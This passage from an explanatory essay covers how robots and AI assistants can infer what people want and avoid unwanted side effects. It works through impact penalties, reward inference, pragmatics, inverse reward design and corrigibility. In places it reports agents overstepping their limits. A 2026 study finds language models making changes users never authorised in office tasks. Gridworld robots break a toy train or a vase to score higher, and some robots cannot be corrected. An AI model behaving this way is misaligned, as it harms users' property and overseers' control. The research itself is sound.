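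They measure distance with *relative reachability*, which counts lost options. Write R(*x*; *y*) for how easily the robot can get from state *x* to state *y*. In the simplest version, this is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The distance is the average loss over all states *s* in the set of states *S*:

*d* = (1/|*S*|) × Σ max(R(reference; *s*) − R(present; *s*), 0)

A kitchen described by only two facts, whether Robbie has used the beans and whether the vase is intact, has four possible states. A robot that has done nothing can still reach all of them. After making coffee, it can reach only the two states without beans, so *d* is 0.5. If it has also broken the vase, it can reach only one state, and *d* is 0.75.

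Now suppose making coffee earns Robbie 10 points and going round the vase loses it 1 point for the extra time. If the penalty is subtracted once, Robbie gets 9 − 0.5*β* for making coffee carefully, 10 − 0.75*β* for making it and breaking the vase, and 0 for doing nothing. It makes the coffee and spares the vase if *β* is between 4 and 18. It breaks the vase to save time if *β* is below 4, and makes no coffee if *β* is above 18.

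A cruder penalty depends only on whether the robot could still return to the reference state. Any irreversible change then incurs the maximum penalty, so a robot that has broken one vase is penalized no further for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that the robot had to push out of its way. With the crude penalty, the robot pushed the box into a corner, where nobody could get it out. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the side, where the robot could move it again. Relative reachability combined with the stepwise reference state passed all three tests. So did Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measure, which tracks how well the robot could still pursue a range of other goals.

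However, relative reachability does not account for value. In the two-fact kitchen, Robbie gets the same penalty for losing a scoop of beans as for losing a vase from Harriet's grandmother, since either loss halves its options. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps by learning the weights from people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility and another penalty of this family protect the agent's own options. Relative reachability has the same flaw. If Robbie puts the mugs on a shelf that only Robbie can reach, it loses no options, but Harriet can no longer get a mug.

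Doing nothing is also a poor standard in some settings. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot driving a car on a winding road. If it does nothing, the car crashes, so a penalty that compares its actions with doing nothing will not penalize it for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans discuss a robot that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. Under the stepwise rule, the robot receives the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterward, so it has no reason to close it.

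Setting *β* is hard too. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans note that the useful range can be so small that a designer who starts with a high value and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does damage. *RLVP* (2026) reports an extreme case from training AI models, in which a penalty with no reward for the outcome drove task success to zero in every run. Researchers still use the stepwise reference state. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) combines it with the agent's estimates of how good or bad the results would be, so that the penalty applies only to harmful changes.

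### What Harriet must have done

Shah and colleagues take Russell's other suggestion and have the robot work out which changes people would mind, using a method called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in between. She has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact.

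The method describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet and which door she is at. Her reward for a state is a weighted sum of these features, and the robot has to find the weights, θ. The method assumes that she is noisily rational, so for any θ the robot can calculate how likely she is to take each action.

The robot knows how actions change the room, so it can also calculate the probability of any complete past, meaning a sequence of states and actions. But it has seen only the last state, *s*₀, so it adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end there:

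p(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ)

It then looks for the θ that makes the present state most likely, with a prior that favours small weights. It does this gradually. At each round, it works out how θ would have to change to make each possible past more likely, and averages these changes, giving more weight to the pasts that best fit the present. Finally, it adds the result to the task it was given:

θ(final) = θ(Alice) + λ × θ(stated)

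The number λ sets how much the stated task counts against the inferred preferences.

Suppose the shortest way across Harriet's kitchen runs through the spot where the vase stands. If she did not care about the vase, she would take the shortcut half the time, and the vase would have about a 0.001 chance of surviving ten crossings. If she did care, she might walk around it 99 times in 100, and its chance would be about 0.90. A robot that starts out thinking both equally likely, and finds the vase intact after ten crossings, should be about 99.9 percent sure that she cares. After a single crossing, it should be only about 66 percent sure. If the vase stands in a corner she never passes, it survives either way, and the robot learns nothing from finding it intact.

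### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simulated rooms made of squares that a robot moves between. In every room except an easy version of one, the stated task left out something Alice wanted. They compared their robot with three others. One pursued only the stated task, one was penalized for any change in the features, and one used relative reachability with a do-nothing reference state.

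| Room | Stated task only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, whole task stated | succeeds | only if the penalty is small | only if the penalty is small | succeeds |
| Batteries, part of the task stated | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
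| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the first room, the method learned a negative weight for broken vases, and its robot walked around the vase. The method also learned a small positive weight for carpets, but only because the paths Alice could have taken usually crossed them.

The second room adds a toy train that runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is one of the features, so a robot penalized for any change is penalized for as long as the train moves. That robot broke the train immediately to stop it. The robot that simulated the past gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it helped to explain the room. Krakovna and colleagues had expected Shah's method to interfere in changing environments, since it relies on the robot's starting state. It did not interfere here, though this is only one room.

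The robot in the orchard had not been given a task. The basket was empty when Alice began and now held two apples, so the method inferred that she wanted apples in it, and the robot kept picking them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given. For example, Robbie might do the washing-up when Harriet has asked for coffee.

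The battery room has a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. The room started with two batteries and now has one, and the train is running. Alice wants the train to keep running and the robot to be at the purple door, but in the hard version she mentions only the door. Under both penalties, using a battery is a side effect, so neither of the robots with those penalties kept the train going. The robot that simulated the past delivered the battery and then waited at the door.

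The method failed on the far-away vase, which was nowhere near Alice's route but directly on the robot's. As with the vase in the corner, Alice would not have broken it whether or not she cared about it, so the method gave broken vases a weight close to zero and the robot walked straight through the vase. The failure disappeared when Shah and colleagues no longer told the robot where Alice had started and had it treat every starting position as equally likely. From some of those positions, her shortest route passed the vase, so its survival was evidence of her preferences again.

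They also gave the method the wrong length of time that Alice had been in the room. When the assumed time was too short, the method learned little, because one or two actions fit many different aims. When it was too long, the method still learned what not to do but got worse at picking apples, since someone who has collected only two apples in a hundred steps can't care much about them.

### Learning the features

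These room examples rely on two strong assumptions, that the robot knows exactly how its world works and that a designer has written the list of features. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaces both with neural networks, although it still uses a simulator. One network learns the features from examples of behaviour in the environment. Others learn to work backwards from a given state, predicting the action and the state that came before it.

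The program starts from the state it observes and simulates backwards to a possible past. It then simulates forwards, assuming the person acts on the preferences it currently estimates, and adjusts the estimate until the two simulations match. Suppose it estimates that Harriet wants the vase broken. The vase is then broken in the forward simulations but not in the backward ones, so the program lowers its estimate of how much she values broken vases.

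Lindner, Shah and colleagues tested this on bodies in a physics simulator. They gave the program a single snapshot of a cheetah-like figure running forwards. The behaviour it learned scored 4,591, compared with 13,236 for a program trained directly on the true reward. A simpler method, which only tries to reach states that resemble the snapshot, scored 6,466. The simpler method also scored higher for running backwards, with 12,443 to the program's 5,730. But when the snapshot showed the figure balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well, while the simpler method produced nothing like balancing.

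They also repeated the gridworld tests and got the behaviour they wanted wherever the original method had, but only with the original hand-written features. A door in a gridworld is just a location, and a network has no way to learn that it is important. The experiments with learned features tested the imitation of skills, so they do not show whether this approach can teach a robot not to break a vase.

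More recent work uses arrangements made by real people. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 online workers arrange household objects in pictured pantries, fridges, cabinets and shelves. They tested whether programs could put away the remaining objects as the same person would have. The best program, which used a language model and was given both the person's earlier arrangements and the half-filled shelves, chose the right place for 59 percent of objects. A program given only the half-filled shelves was right for 37 percent in environments of a kind it had trained on.

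The present state of a kitchen helps, but a record of how the person arranged it before helps more. The language model was a GPT-4 version from 2023, and a current one might do better. Some of the misses are not really mistakes, because people often put the same thing in different places on different days. A stray object, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, could mislead the program. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) explains people's arrangements with four considerations: where things fit, how easy they are to reach, what people use together and where others would expect to find them.

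### Beans, neglect and other people

Fetching coffee always uses something up, so the condition in Russell's argument never holds exactly. Shah and colleagues come closest to this problem in their battery room example, where the robot saw that Alice had used a battery and concluded that it could use another. Robbie could likewise infer from an open bag of beans beside a used filter that Harriet does not mind using up beans.

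But a missing battery could mean either that someone wanted the train to run or that they disliked batteries. The method cannot distinguish the two, and it inferred some of each. A robot that took the open bag to mean that Harriet wanted fewer beans would make more coffee than she asked for. Robbie also can't learn from the kitchen how much she would pay for a cup.

People also want some side effects. A penalty on any change would discourage Robbie from putting away milk that Harriet had left out. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans imagine a program that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The program might choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. If it found a way to capture carbon dioxide at no cost, the penalty would discourage that too.

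Russell's premise is that people have arranged the world roughly as they like it, but neglect can make this false. Lindner, Shah and colleagues mention Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot that fetches Bob's coffee and leaves the mess alone does him no harm. A robot that infers from the mess that Bob likes untidy rooms could go on to make other rooms untidy, so in this case leaving the mess alone is safer than inferring his preferences from it.

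Poverty raises the same difficulty. Suppose Harriet drinks instant coffee because she can't afford beans. If Robbie assumes that she could have bought either, it will conclude that she prefers instant and bring it to her even when her employer is paying. Shah's method judges what people did against what they could have done, so it can avoid this mistake in principle, but only if the robot's model of Harriet's options includes her budget. Jeon and colleagues call such unstated sets of options risky, since the robot does not observe them and may get them wrong.

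Many rooms are also arranged by several people, but Lindner, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a single person arranged everything. In an office kitchen, Robbie might decide that Harriet likes the mugs on the top shelf when a taller colleague put them there. Leaving the mugs there is still polite, but it favours whoever had the most say over the kitchen.

The world can also suit people without anyone having arranged it. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody put it there, so their method would not infer that people want it, but a robot that left the air alone would do no harm.

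Even when the robot infers Harriet's preferences correctly, they conflict with her request, because they usually favour the present state and she wants to change it. Shah and colleagues recognise that adding the two together with a weight λ is a crude compromise. They suggest separating what the person was doing ("go to the black door") from the conditions she respected while doing it ("don't break vases"), and keeping only the conditions. They do not yet have a way to do this. They also suggest that the robot could tell Harriet about the conflict and ask her what to do.

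### From gridworlds to kitchens

A gridworld can prove that a design is faulty. The robot broke the train because doing so earned the highest score. A larger or more realistic room would not remove that incentive by itself, and would only make it harder to notice.

Success in a gridworld is much weaker evidence. Researchers designed each room to display one property. They included the number of broken vases in the robot's list of features, which solved much of the frame problem by identifying breakages in advance as something that might matter. They also tuned *β* and λ to get the best results, and for *β* they used a score that reflected the designer's real wishes. No such score exists for Harriet's kitchen. The calculation would also be difficult there, because Krakovna and colleagues compute reachability between all pairs of states, and a kitchen described by only thirty yes-or-no facts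 has about a billion states and a billion billion pairs.

Tests of current systems come closer to real errands, although most are still simulated. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) put OpenAI's model in control of a robot in a simulated apartment. While tidying a desk, the robot moved a book, but its arm knocked other things to the floor and pushed the monitor out of place. While putting away groceries, it opened the fridge for the milk and left the door open for nearly eight minutes as it carried fruit to the table. Checking only the book's position and the fridge at the end would have missed both problems. These are only a few episodes, but they suggest that a robot must notice what it is changing to leave everything else as it was, which the gridworlds don't test.

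Software agents also make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers wrote out which changes the user had authorised, which amounts to solving the frame problem by hand. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and commenting on a linked internal ticket is unauthorised. When the request was clear, 4.1 percent of the runs that reached the goal also made an unauthorised change. With ambiguous requests included, the figure was 12.8 percent. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

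*HomeLoop* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks, found that models generally intervened wrongly more often than they failed to act. One model, Gemma, often did too little, and the researchers concluded that restraint alone is not enough. Gemma also succeeded in 60.3 percent of cases in the main house but only 42.0 percent in ten other homes, so results from one house, even one simulated in detail, can be a poor predictor of results in others.

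## What the act of asking reveals

Harriet could have asked for tea, set a price limit or gone to the kitchen herself, and Robbie can learn something about what she wants from the fact that she did none of these. Russell told the Future of Life Institute that what we ask for is evidence of what we really want but "not ground truth".

How much Robbie can learn from Harriet's request depends on what she would have said if she had wanted something else. The earlier estimate of how much she values a cup used made-up probabilities that she would ask at each possible value. To estimate those probabilities better, Robbie needs a theory of why people say what they say. Pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond their literal words, has several such theories.

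Much of the field goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose *Logic and Conversation* (1975) described conversation as a cooperative effort in which each remark should suit the purpose of the exchange at that point. In his view, speakers should say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, keep to what is relevant, and be clear and brief. Grice thought people expect the same of practical help. For example, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

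Listeners can use these expectations to infer what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut or had no petrol, so the driver can infer that the passer-by thinks it may be open and have petrol to sell. Grice called something conveyed this way, without being stated, an *implicature*.

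Listeners infer what a speaker wants so easily that they rarely notice doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* points out that "Could you close the door?" is a question in form, but people usually respond by closing the door. A robot that only answered "Yes" to "Could you fetch some coffee?" would have missed the request, even if it understood every word.

### What Harriet must believe

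Russell applies this reasoning to the coffee errand. Harriet's request would make no sense if she thought there was no coffee nearby or that it was exorbitantly expensive. Following Grice's general pattern, Robbie can reason that there is no sign she is joking or being uncooperative, that she knows Robbie can work out what her request implies, and that she has done nothing to prevent it. So Robbie may conclude that she thinks coffee is available nearby at a price she would pay.

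This lets Robbie spend money, which the all-else-equal definition could not do. If coffee costs about what Harriet would expect, her request shows that she thinks it is worth the price, so Robbie can buy it. If the nearest cup is two hundred miles away or costs $22, she probably did not consider that possibility when she asked, so her request is no evidence that she would accept it. Russell suggests that Robbie should then tell her the distance or price.

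The price that matters is the one Harriet expects, which may differ from the usual price. Suppose she has just moved from a village where coffee costs $1 to a city where it costs $7. Seven dollars is normal there, but she did not have it in mind when she spoke. Robbie would have to keep track of both the prices and what Harriet knows about them. In Grice's account, listener and speaker must likewise share the relevant background knowledge, and each must know or assume that the other has it.

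Harriet can also block the inference by adding a few words, which Grice called cancelling an implicature. "Fetch me some coffee, whatever it costs" would remove the price limit without changing what she asks for.

### Asking for coffee that isn't there

Robbie learns what Harriet believes from her request, but her beliefs can be wrong. In Russell's desert gas station example, she asks for coffee that the station doesn't have.

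Once Robbie finds that there is no coffee, it knows that Harriet was wrong about what was available. To work out what she would have chosen from the real options, it has to consider what she thought they were. Suppose Robbie gives a 40 percent chance that she wants the taste of coffee and a 60 percent chance that she only needs caffeine. The station sells iced tea for $3, which is worth $6 to her if she needs caffeine and nothing if she wants the taste of coffee. If she wants the taste, she will always ask for coffee. If she needs caffeine, she will ask for coffee when she thinks it is the only choice, but might ask for tea half the time when she knows that tea is for sale.

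| What Harriet thought was for sale | Chance that she wants the taste, after she asks | Average gain from buying the tea |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | 40% | $0.60 |
| Coffee and iced tea | 57% | −$0.43 |

Her request for coffee is evidence against buying the tea only if she knew the tea was available. The same request in the same shop therefore justifies buying the tea if she didn't know about it, but not if she did.

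Grice noted that a listener often has several possible explanations for a remark, and that the list may be open-ended. Harriet might also have asked because she wanted a few minutes alone, or because she remembered a different station. This limits Robbie's reasoning, because it can assign probabilities only to explanations it has thought of.

### Two cups on the counter

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting pragmatic reasoning in language games*, expressed part of Grice's account of this reasoning mathematically. Their model, known as the Rational Speech Act model, assumes that speakers choose words to be informative and that listeners allow for this when interpreting them.

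Suppose two cups stand on the counter, one of black coffee and one of milky coffee. Harriet wants one of them and can say either "coffee" or "milky coffee". "Milky coffee" fits only one cup, but "coffee" fits both, so a literal listener who hears "coffee" gives each cup a probability of 1/2.

The speaker in the model prefers words that fit fewer objects. She chooses among the words that are true of her object with probability proportional to 1/|*w*|, where |*w*| is the number of objects that the word *w* fits. For the black cup, only "coffee" is true, so she always says it. For the milky cup, "coffee" has weight 1/2 and "milky coffee" has weight 1, so she says "coffee" a third of the time and "milky coffee" two-thirds.

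The reasoning listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

P(cup | word) = P(word | cup) × P(cup) / Σ P(word | cup′) × P(cup′)

The sum runs over all the cups. If the black cup and the one with milk are equally likely at the start, the probability that Harriet wants the black one after she asks for "coffee" is 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4. She never said "black", but she would probably have mentioned the milk if she had wanted it.

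The starting probabilities matter as much as the words. If Harriet takes milk nine days out of ten, the probability that she wants her coffee black starts at 0.1 and rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 0.25, so Robbie should bring the milky one.

The full model also includes the effort of speaking and how carefully the speaker chooses her words. If saying "milky" is enough trouble that she leaves it out half the time when she wants milk, the probability that she wants the black cup is 2/3. If she never bothers to say it, the probability falls back to 1/2, and Robbie learns nothing from her not mentioning milk. If she is very careful and almost always mentions milk when she wants it, the probability is close to 1.

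### How well the model predicts people

Frank and Goodman tested the model online with 745 people in the United States. Each person saw three objects, such as a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and divided a bet of 100 among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. A second group bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured how likely people thought each object was before hearing anything useful. A third group did the same with a real word, such as "blue".

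The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of this success was easy, because when a word fits only one object, any sensible theory predicts that listeners will choose it. Without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, calculated that reasoning about the speaker could single out one object in only about 17 percent of those trials. They repeated the study with 3,374 people and more of the difficult cases. They also compared the model with a simpler one, in which listeners consider only the objects the word fits and choose among them by how much each stands out. The simpler model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87. Without the predictions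 of 0 and 100, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.52.

In the most telling cases, people saw something like a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, and heard "blue". Someone who meant the mitt could have said "mitt", so the blue boot is the better guess. If all three objects are equally likely beforehand, the Rational Speech Act model assigns the blue boot a probability of 60 percent. In the first experiment, 49 percent of listeners chose it, no better than chance. In the second, 64 percent chose it when they heard "blue", but only 45 percent did when they heard "boot".

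These results look bad for the model, but they are less discouraging for Robbie, which is the listener and needs people to be informative when they speak. People usually were informative when Sikos and colleagues asked them to describe the objects. For the mitt, 94 percent said "mitt", and for the green boot, 90 percent said "green". The model predicts only 67 percent in each case. For the blue boot, where neither word is more informative, 32 percent said "blue" and 68 percent said "boot".

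A robot that used these rates and began with equal probabilities would give the blue boot an 84 percent chance after hearing "blue" and 87 percent after "boot". The human listeners ignored most of that information. Robbie could therefore understand such requests better than a person would, provided Harriet speaks to it as these people spoke.

Someone asking Robbie for coffee may not be in the same position as the people in the experiment, who saw every object, had to pick one of two words, and answered a single question for 33 cents with no real listener. Sikos and colleagues contrast this with a dinner guest who says "pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. You pass the one near you, because the guest could reach the other without help. In a kitchen, Robbie has this kind of evidence as well as the words.

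### Combining words with actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a program that uses both a person's words and their actions. Inverse planning means working out a person's goal by asking which goals would make their actions sensible.

The program models a person who has a goal and makes a plan for both herself and the robot. She carries out her own part and may also speak, putting a few of the plan's main steps into words. A language model estimates how likely her exact wording is for each choice of steps. The program then scores each possible goal by multiplying its prior probability by the chances of her actions and her words if she had that goal.

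Suppose Harriet walks to the kettle and says, "Can you get me a spoon?" Before she did either, Robbie thought she was equally likely to be making coffee or soup. If she were making coffee, she would walk to the kettle 80 percent of the time and ask for a spoon 30 percent of the time. If she were making soup, she would walk to the kettle 20 percent of the time and ask for a spoon 60 percent of the time. From the request alone, the probability of coffee is 1/3. The probability of both the walk and the request is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 if she is making coffee and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if she is making soup, so the probability of coffee rises to 2/3 and Robbie should bring a teaspoon.

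The program leaves the robot's own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise, a robot that had been standing still might treat its idleness as part of Harriet's plan and conclude she wanted something that needed no help.

It then chooses the action that burdens the person least, on average, across her possible goals. In one test, a player asks the robot to unlock a red door when there are two, and the robot opens the one that leads to both gems she might want. Harriet's helper could similarly put the kettle on, which helps with either tea or coffee.

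Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used two sets of problems. In 30 puzzles, a player wanted one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors, and the robot could fetch keys or open doors. In 25 problems in a simulated home, the robot helped with tasks such as laying a table. For example, if the person puts out three plates and asks for "the forks and knives", the robot has to infer that she needs three of each. For comparison, 100 people in the United States each judged 15 of the puzzles.

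| Method | Puzzles: probability given to the true goal | Puzzles: share of chosen help that was right | Home: probability given to the true goal | Home: share of chosen help that was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | not tested | not tested |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Literal reading (best version) | no goal inferred | 0.65 | no goal inferred | 0.64 |
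| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |

No method could give the true goal a probability of 1, because the evidence in some problems fits more than one goal. Plans based on the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as those from CLIPS. CLIPS's judgements about goals had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.85 for a typical individual's.

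In one puzzle, a player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetches both, while the robots that take the request literally fetch only one. A robot would make the same kind of mistake if Harriet asked for coffee for a meeting and it brought one cup.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, did worst. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues showed it only the last frame of each animation that the people saw. Language models have improved a lot since then, so this result is weak evidence about current ones. The words-only and actions-only comparisons will stay useful longer, because they use the same program with part of the evidence removed.

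The test also suited CLIPS in some ways. The researchers wrote the problems themselves, and the robot helped a simulated person who followed the same sort of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also checks every possible goal, which would be impossible in a real home with thousands of them. And it assumes that the person plans from the true state of the world. Harriet's plan at the gas station includes a coffee pot that is not there, so CLIPS cannot account for her request well.

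### A rule and the place it was written for

A designer's instructions pose much the same problem as Harriet's. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Russell co-wrote, argues that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the settings the designer had in mind. The paper compares the designer to a speaker and the robot to a listener reasoning about what the speaker means.

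Their example is Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot takes her rule literally, it might drive through lava when it meets some. But if it considers where she wrote the rule, it can reason that adding a large penalty for lava would have produced the same trips on her test ground, so the missing penalty is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

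In the formal version, a rule is a list of weights on features, such as distance travelled or squares of grass crossed. Let *w* be the weights Alice wrote and *w*\* the weights she really wants. Let φ(*w*) be the average features of the trips the robot would make on the test ground if it followed *w*. Then

P(*w* | *w*\*) ∝ exp(β × *w*\* · φ(*w*))

The product *w*\* · φ(*w*) measures how good those trips would be by Alice's true standards. She is more likely to write rules that lead to good trips, and β sets how reliably she does so. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get the probability of each possible *w*\*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a quicker approximation, in which the robot pretends it has watched an expert make those trips β times and works out what the expert wanted.

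A designer who tests Robbie in an office with free coffee is in Alice's position. Suppose the rule gives Robbie 10 points for coffee and includes nothing about money. Since Robbie never had to pay, any penalty for spending would have led to the same behaviour. Suppose also that the true penalty is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 5 points per dollar, so that the average is 2.

Outside the office, a Robbie that follows the written rule literally buys the $22 cup, because the rule has no penalty for spending. A Robbie that uses the average penalty buys a $3 cup, which is worth 10 − 6 = 4 points, but refuses the $22 one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose a more cautious method that plans for the worst case, so their robot would refuse even the $3 cup, since it might be worth 10 − 15 = −5 points.

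The robot trained in simulated landscapes without lava and was then tested in ones with 5 percent lava. It entered lava less often than a robot that took the rule literally, even in a harder version where it received only 50 numerical readings for each square and had no category for lava. All the methods did much worse when a program first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like the target.

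Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything its designer did not consider will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect that letting the robot go back to the designer with questions will be key to fixing this. They also assume that designers make random errors, although people's omissions are probably systematic. Most of us would forget to mention money, for example, and for the same reasons. No human designers took part, so the experiments tested what the method does with a misleading rule, not how people come to write one.

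A robot could learn more about what a person wants by collecting evidence from several places. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate rule for each setting, and the robot treats each rule as an observation and combines them. The researchers found that this made the designer's work easier and the robot's results better. A robot could combine Harriet's requests in the same way, learning more from what she asked for in the office, at home and in an expensive airport than from any one request alone.

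### When one move is enough

Assistance games treat all of this as a single problem, since the person knows that the robot will interpret what she does. But solving one exactly usually takes too much computation for a robot to do while it works. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which the robot can become certain of the person's goal after her first informative action.

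In one example, a person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes from blocks. They have already stacked one block on another. The wide shape needs two more blocks, both at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each will add one block, and the person goes first.

Suppose the robot reads her move literally, as if she were working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to put her block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start at the side or on top, so she chooses the side half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is *b*, a block at the side raises it only to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With *b* = 0.2, that is 1/3. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side, which also makes the tall shape.

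If *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants the wide shape therefore has no way to get it, however sensible the robot thinks she is. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that the person cannot correct it.

In their solution, the robot imagines a person who knows that a literal robot, which sometimes makes mistakes, will react to her move. Each correctly placed block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. With *b* = 0.2 and a fairly error-prone imagined robot, a person who wants the tall shape can expect about 1.76 points if she puts her block on top and 1.32 if she puts it at the side, so she should put it on top. Someone who wants the wide shape should put it at the side. The real robot can therefore infer from a block at the side that she wants the wide shape, and it is nearly certain of this if it assumes that she nearly always makes the better move.

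The black cup has one true description and the milky cup has two, just as the wide shape has one useful first move and the tall shape has two. But Harriet can always make her request clear by saying "black coffee", while the person with the blocks has no third move that would make the goal clear.

Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result under two conditions. Each goal must have first moves that are best for that goal alone, and using them to signal must not leave the person worse off. The robot can check both conditions quickly because the computing time grows in proportion to the product of the numbers of goals, possible human moves, and possible robot moves.

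The idea was tested by calculation, without human players. It relies on people noticing the benefit of signalling, which can be tiny. In the example, someone who wants the tall shape gains 0.44 points by choosing the top. If the imagined robot chose its own moves ten times as sharply, the gain would be only about 0.003, which few people would notice.

### People who don't speak as the model assumes

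Harriet may not be signalling at all. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a robot always does worse when it treats someone who is just doing the job as though she were deliberately teaching it than when it makes the opposite mistake.

The blocks show why. Take *b* = 0.2 again and work out how often the team builds the shape that the person wants.

| | Person thinks only of the task | Person also signals |
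|---|---|---|
| Robot reads moves literally | 80% | 80% |
| Robot expects signals | 60% | 100% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which is right 80 percent of the time. The robot that expects signals is always right with people who send them, but with people who don't, it builds the wide shape whenever someone who wants the tall one happens to start at the side. It is right more often than the literal robot only if more than half of its users signal.

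Lazarski and Fisac answer that a robot that expects signals responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, so people have more control over the result. This is a fair point about people who use the robot repeatedly. Someone who got the wrong shape could learn to start on top next time, while nobody could teach the literal robot to build the wide shape. The point is weaker for a visitor who uses the robot only once.

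Some departures from the models are simple errors. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) notes that the basic Rational Speech Act model gives no probability to objects that a word does not fit. People sometimes choose such objects anyway, and a single case is enough to rule out the model. Similarly, if Harriet said "milky coffee" by mistake, the basic model would make Robbie certain that she wanted the milky cup, even if she had taken her coffee black every day for years. Allowing a small chance of a slip, as in the earlier example with the noisy request, solves this.

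Speakers' habits are harder to allow for. The speakers Sikos and colleagues studied preferred nouns to adjectives. When a shape word and a colour word were equally informative, they chose the shape word 70 percent of the time. Harriet may leave out "milky" simply because that is how she talks, and a robot that inferred she wanted black coffee would keep bringing her the wrong drink.

People also differ in how far they consider their listener. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) estimates this for each person by fitting a model to what people said and chose in games like the one with the boots. Robbie could do something similar with Harriet's past requests. If she has usually mentioned milk when she wanted it, not mentioning it is good evidence that she wants black coffee. If she has often wanted milk without mentioning it, Robbie should rely on what she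 usually drinks.

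## When a question is worth asking

If Harriet's words and habits still leave Robbie unsure what to bring, it can ask her. But questions take up her time, and a robot that asked about everything would be as annoying as one that guessed badly. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, gives a rule for when to ask.

Suppose the right drink is worth 10 to Harriet and the wrong one 2, and Robbie is 70 percent sure that she wants coffee rather than tea. If Robbie guesses coffee, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. If it asks and she answers correctly, she gets the right drink, worth 10. Her answer is worth 2.4, so Robbie should ask if the question burdens her by less than that. If Robbie is 95 percent sure, guessing yields 9.6, so it should ask only if the burden is less than 0.4.

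This difference is the *value of information*, the expected improvement in Robbie's decision from getting an answer. Here it equals the chance that the guess is wrong times the 8 points a mistake would lose. If the wrong drink were worth 9, asking when Robbie is 70 percent sure would be worth only 0.3. If the wrong milk would make Harriet ill, at a utility of −100, asking would be worth 5.5 even if Robbie were 95 percent sure which milk was safe.

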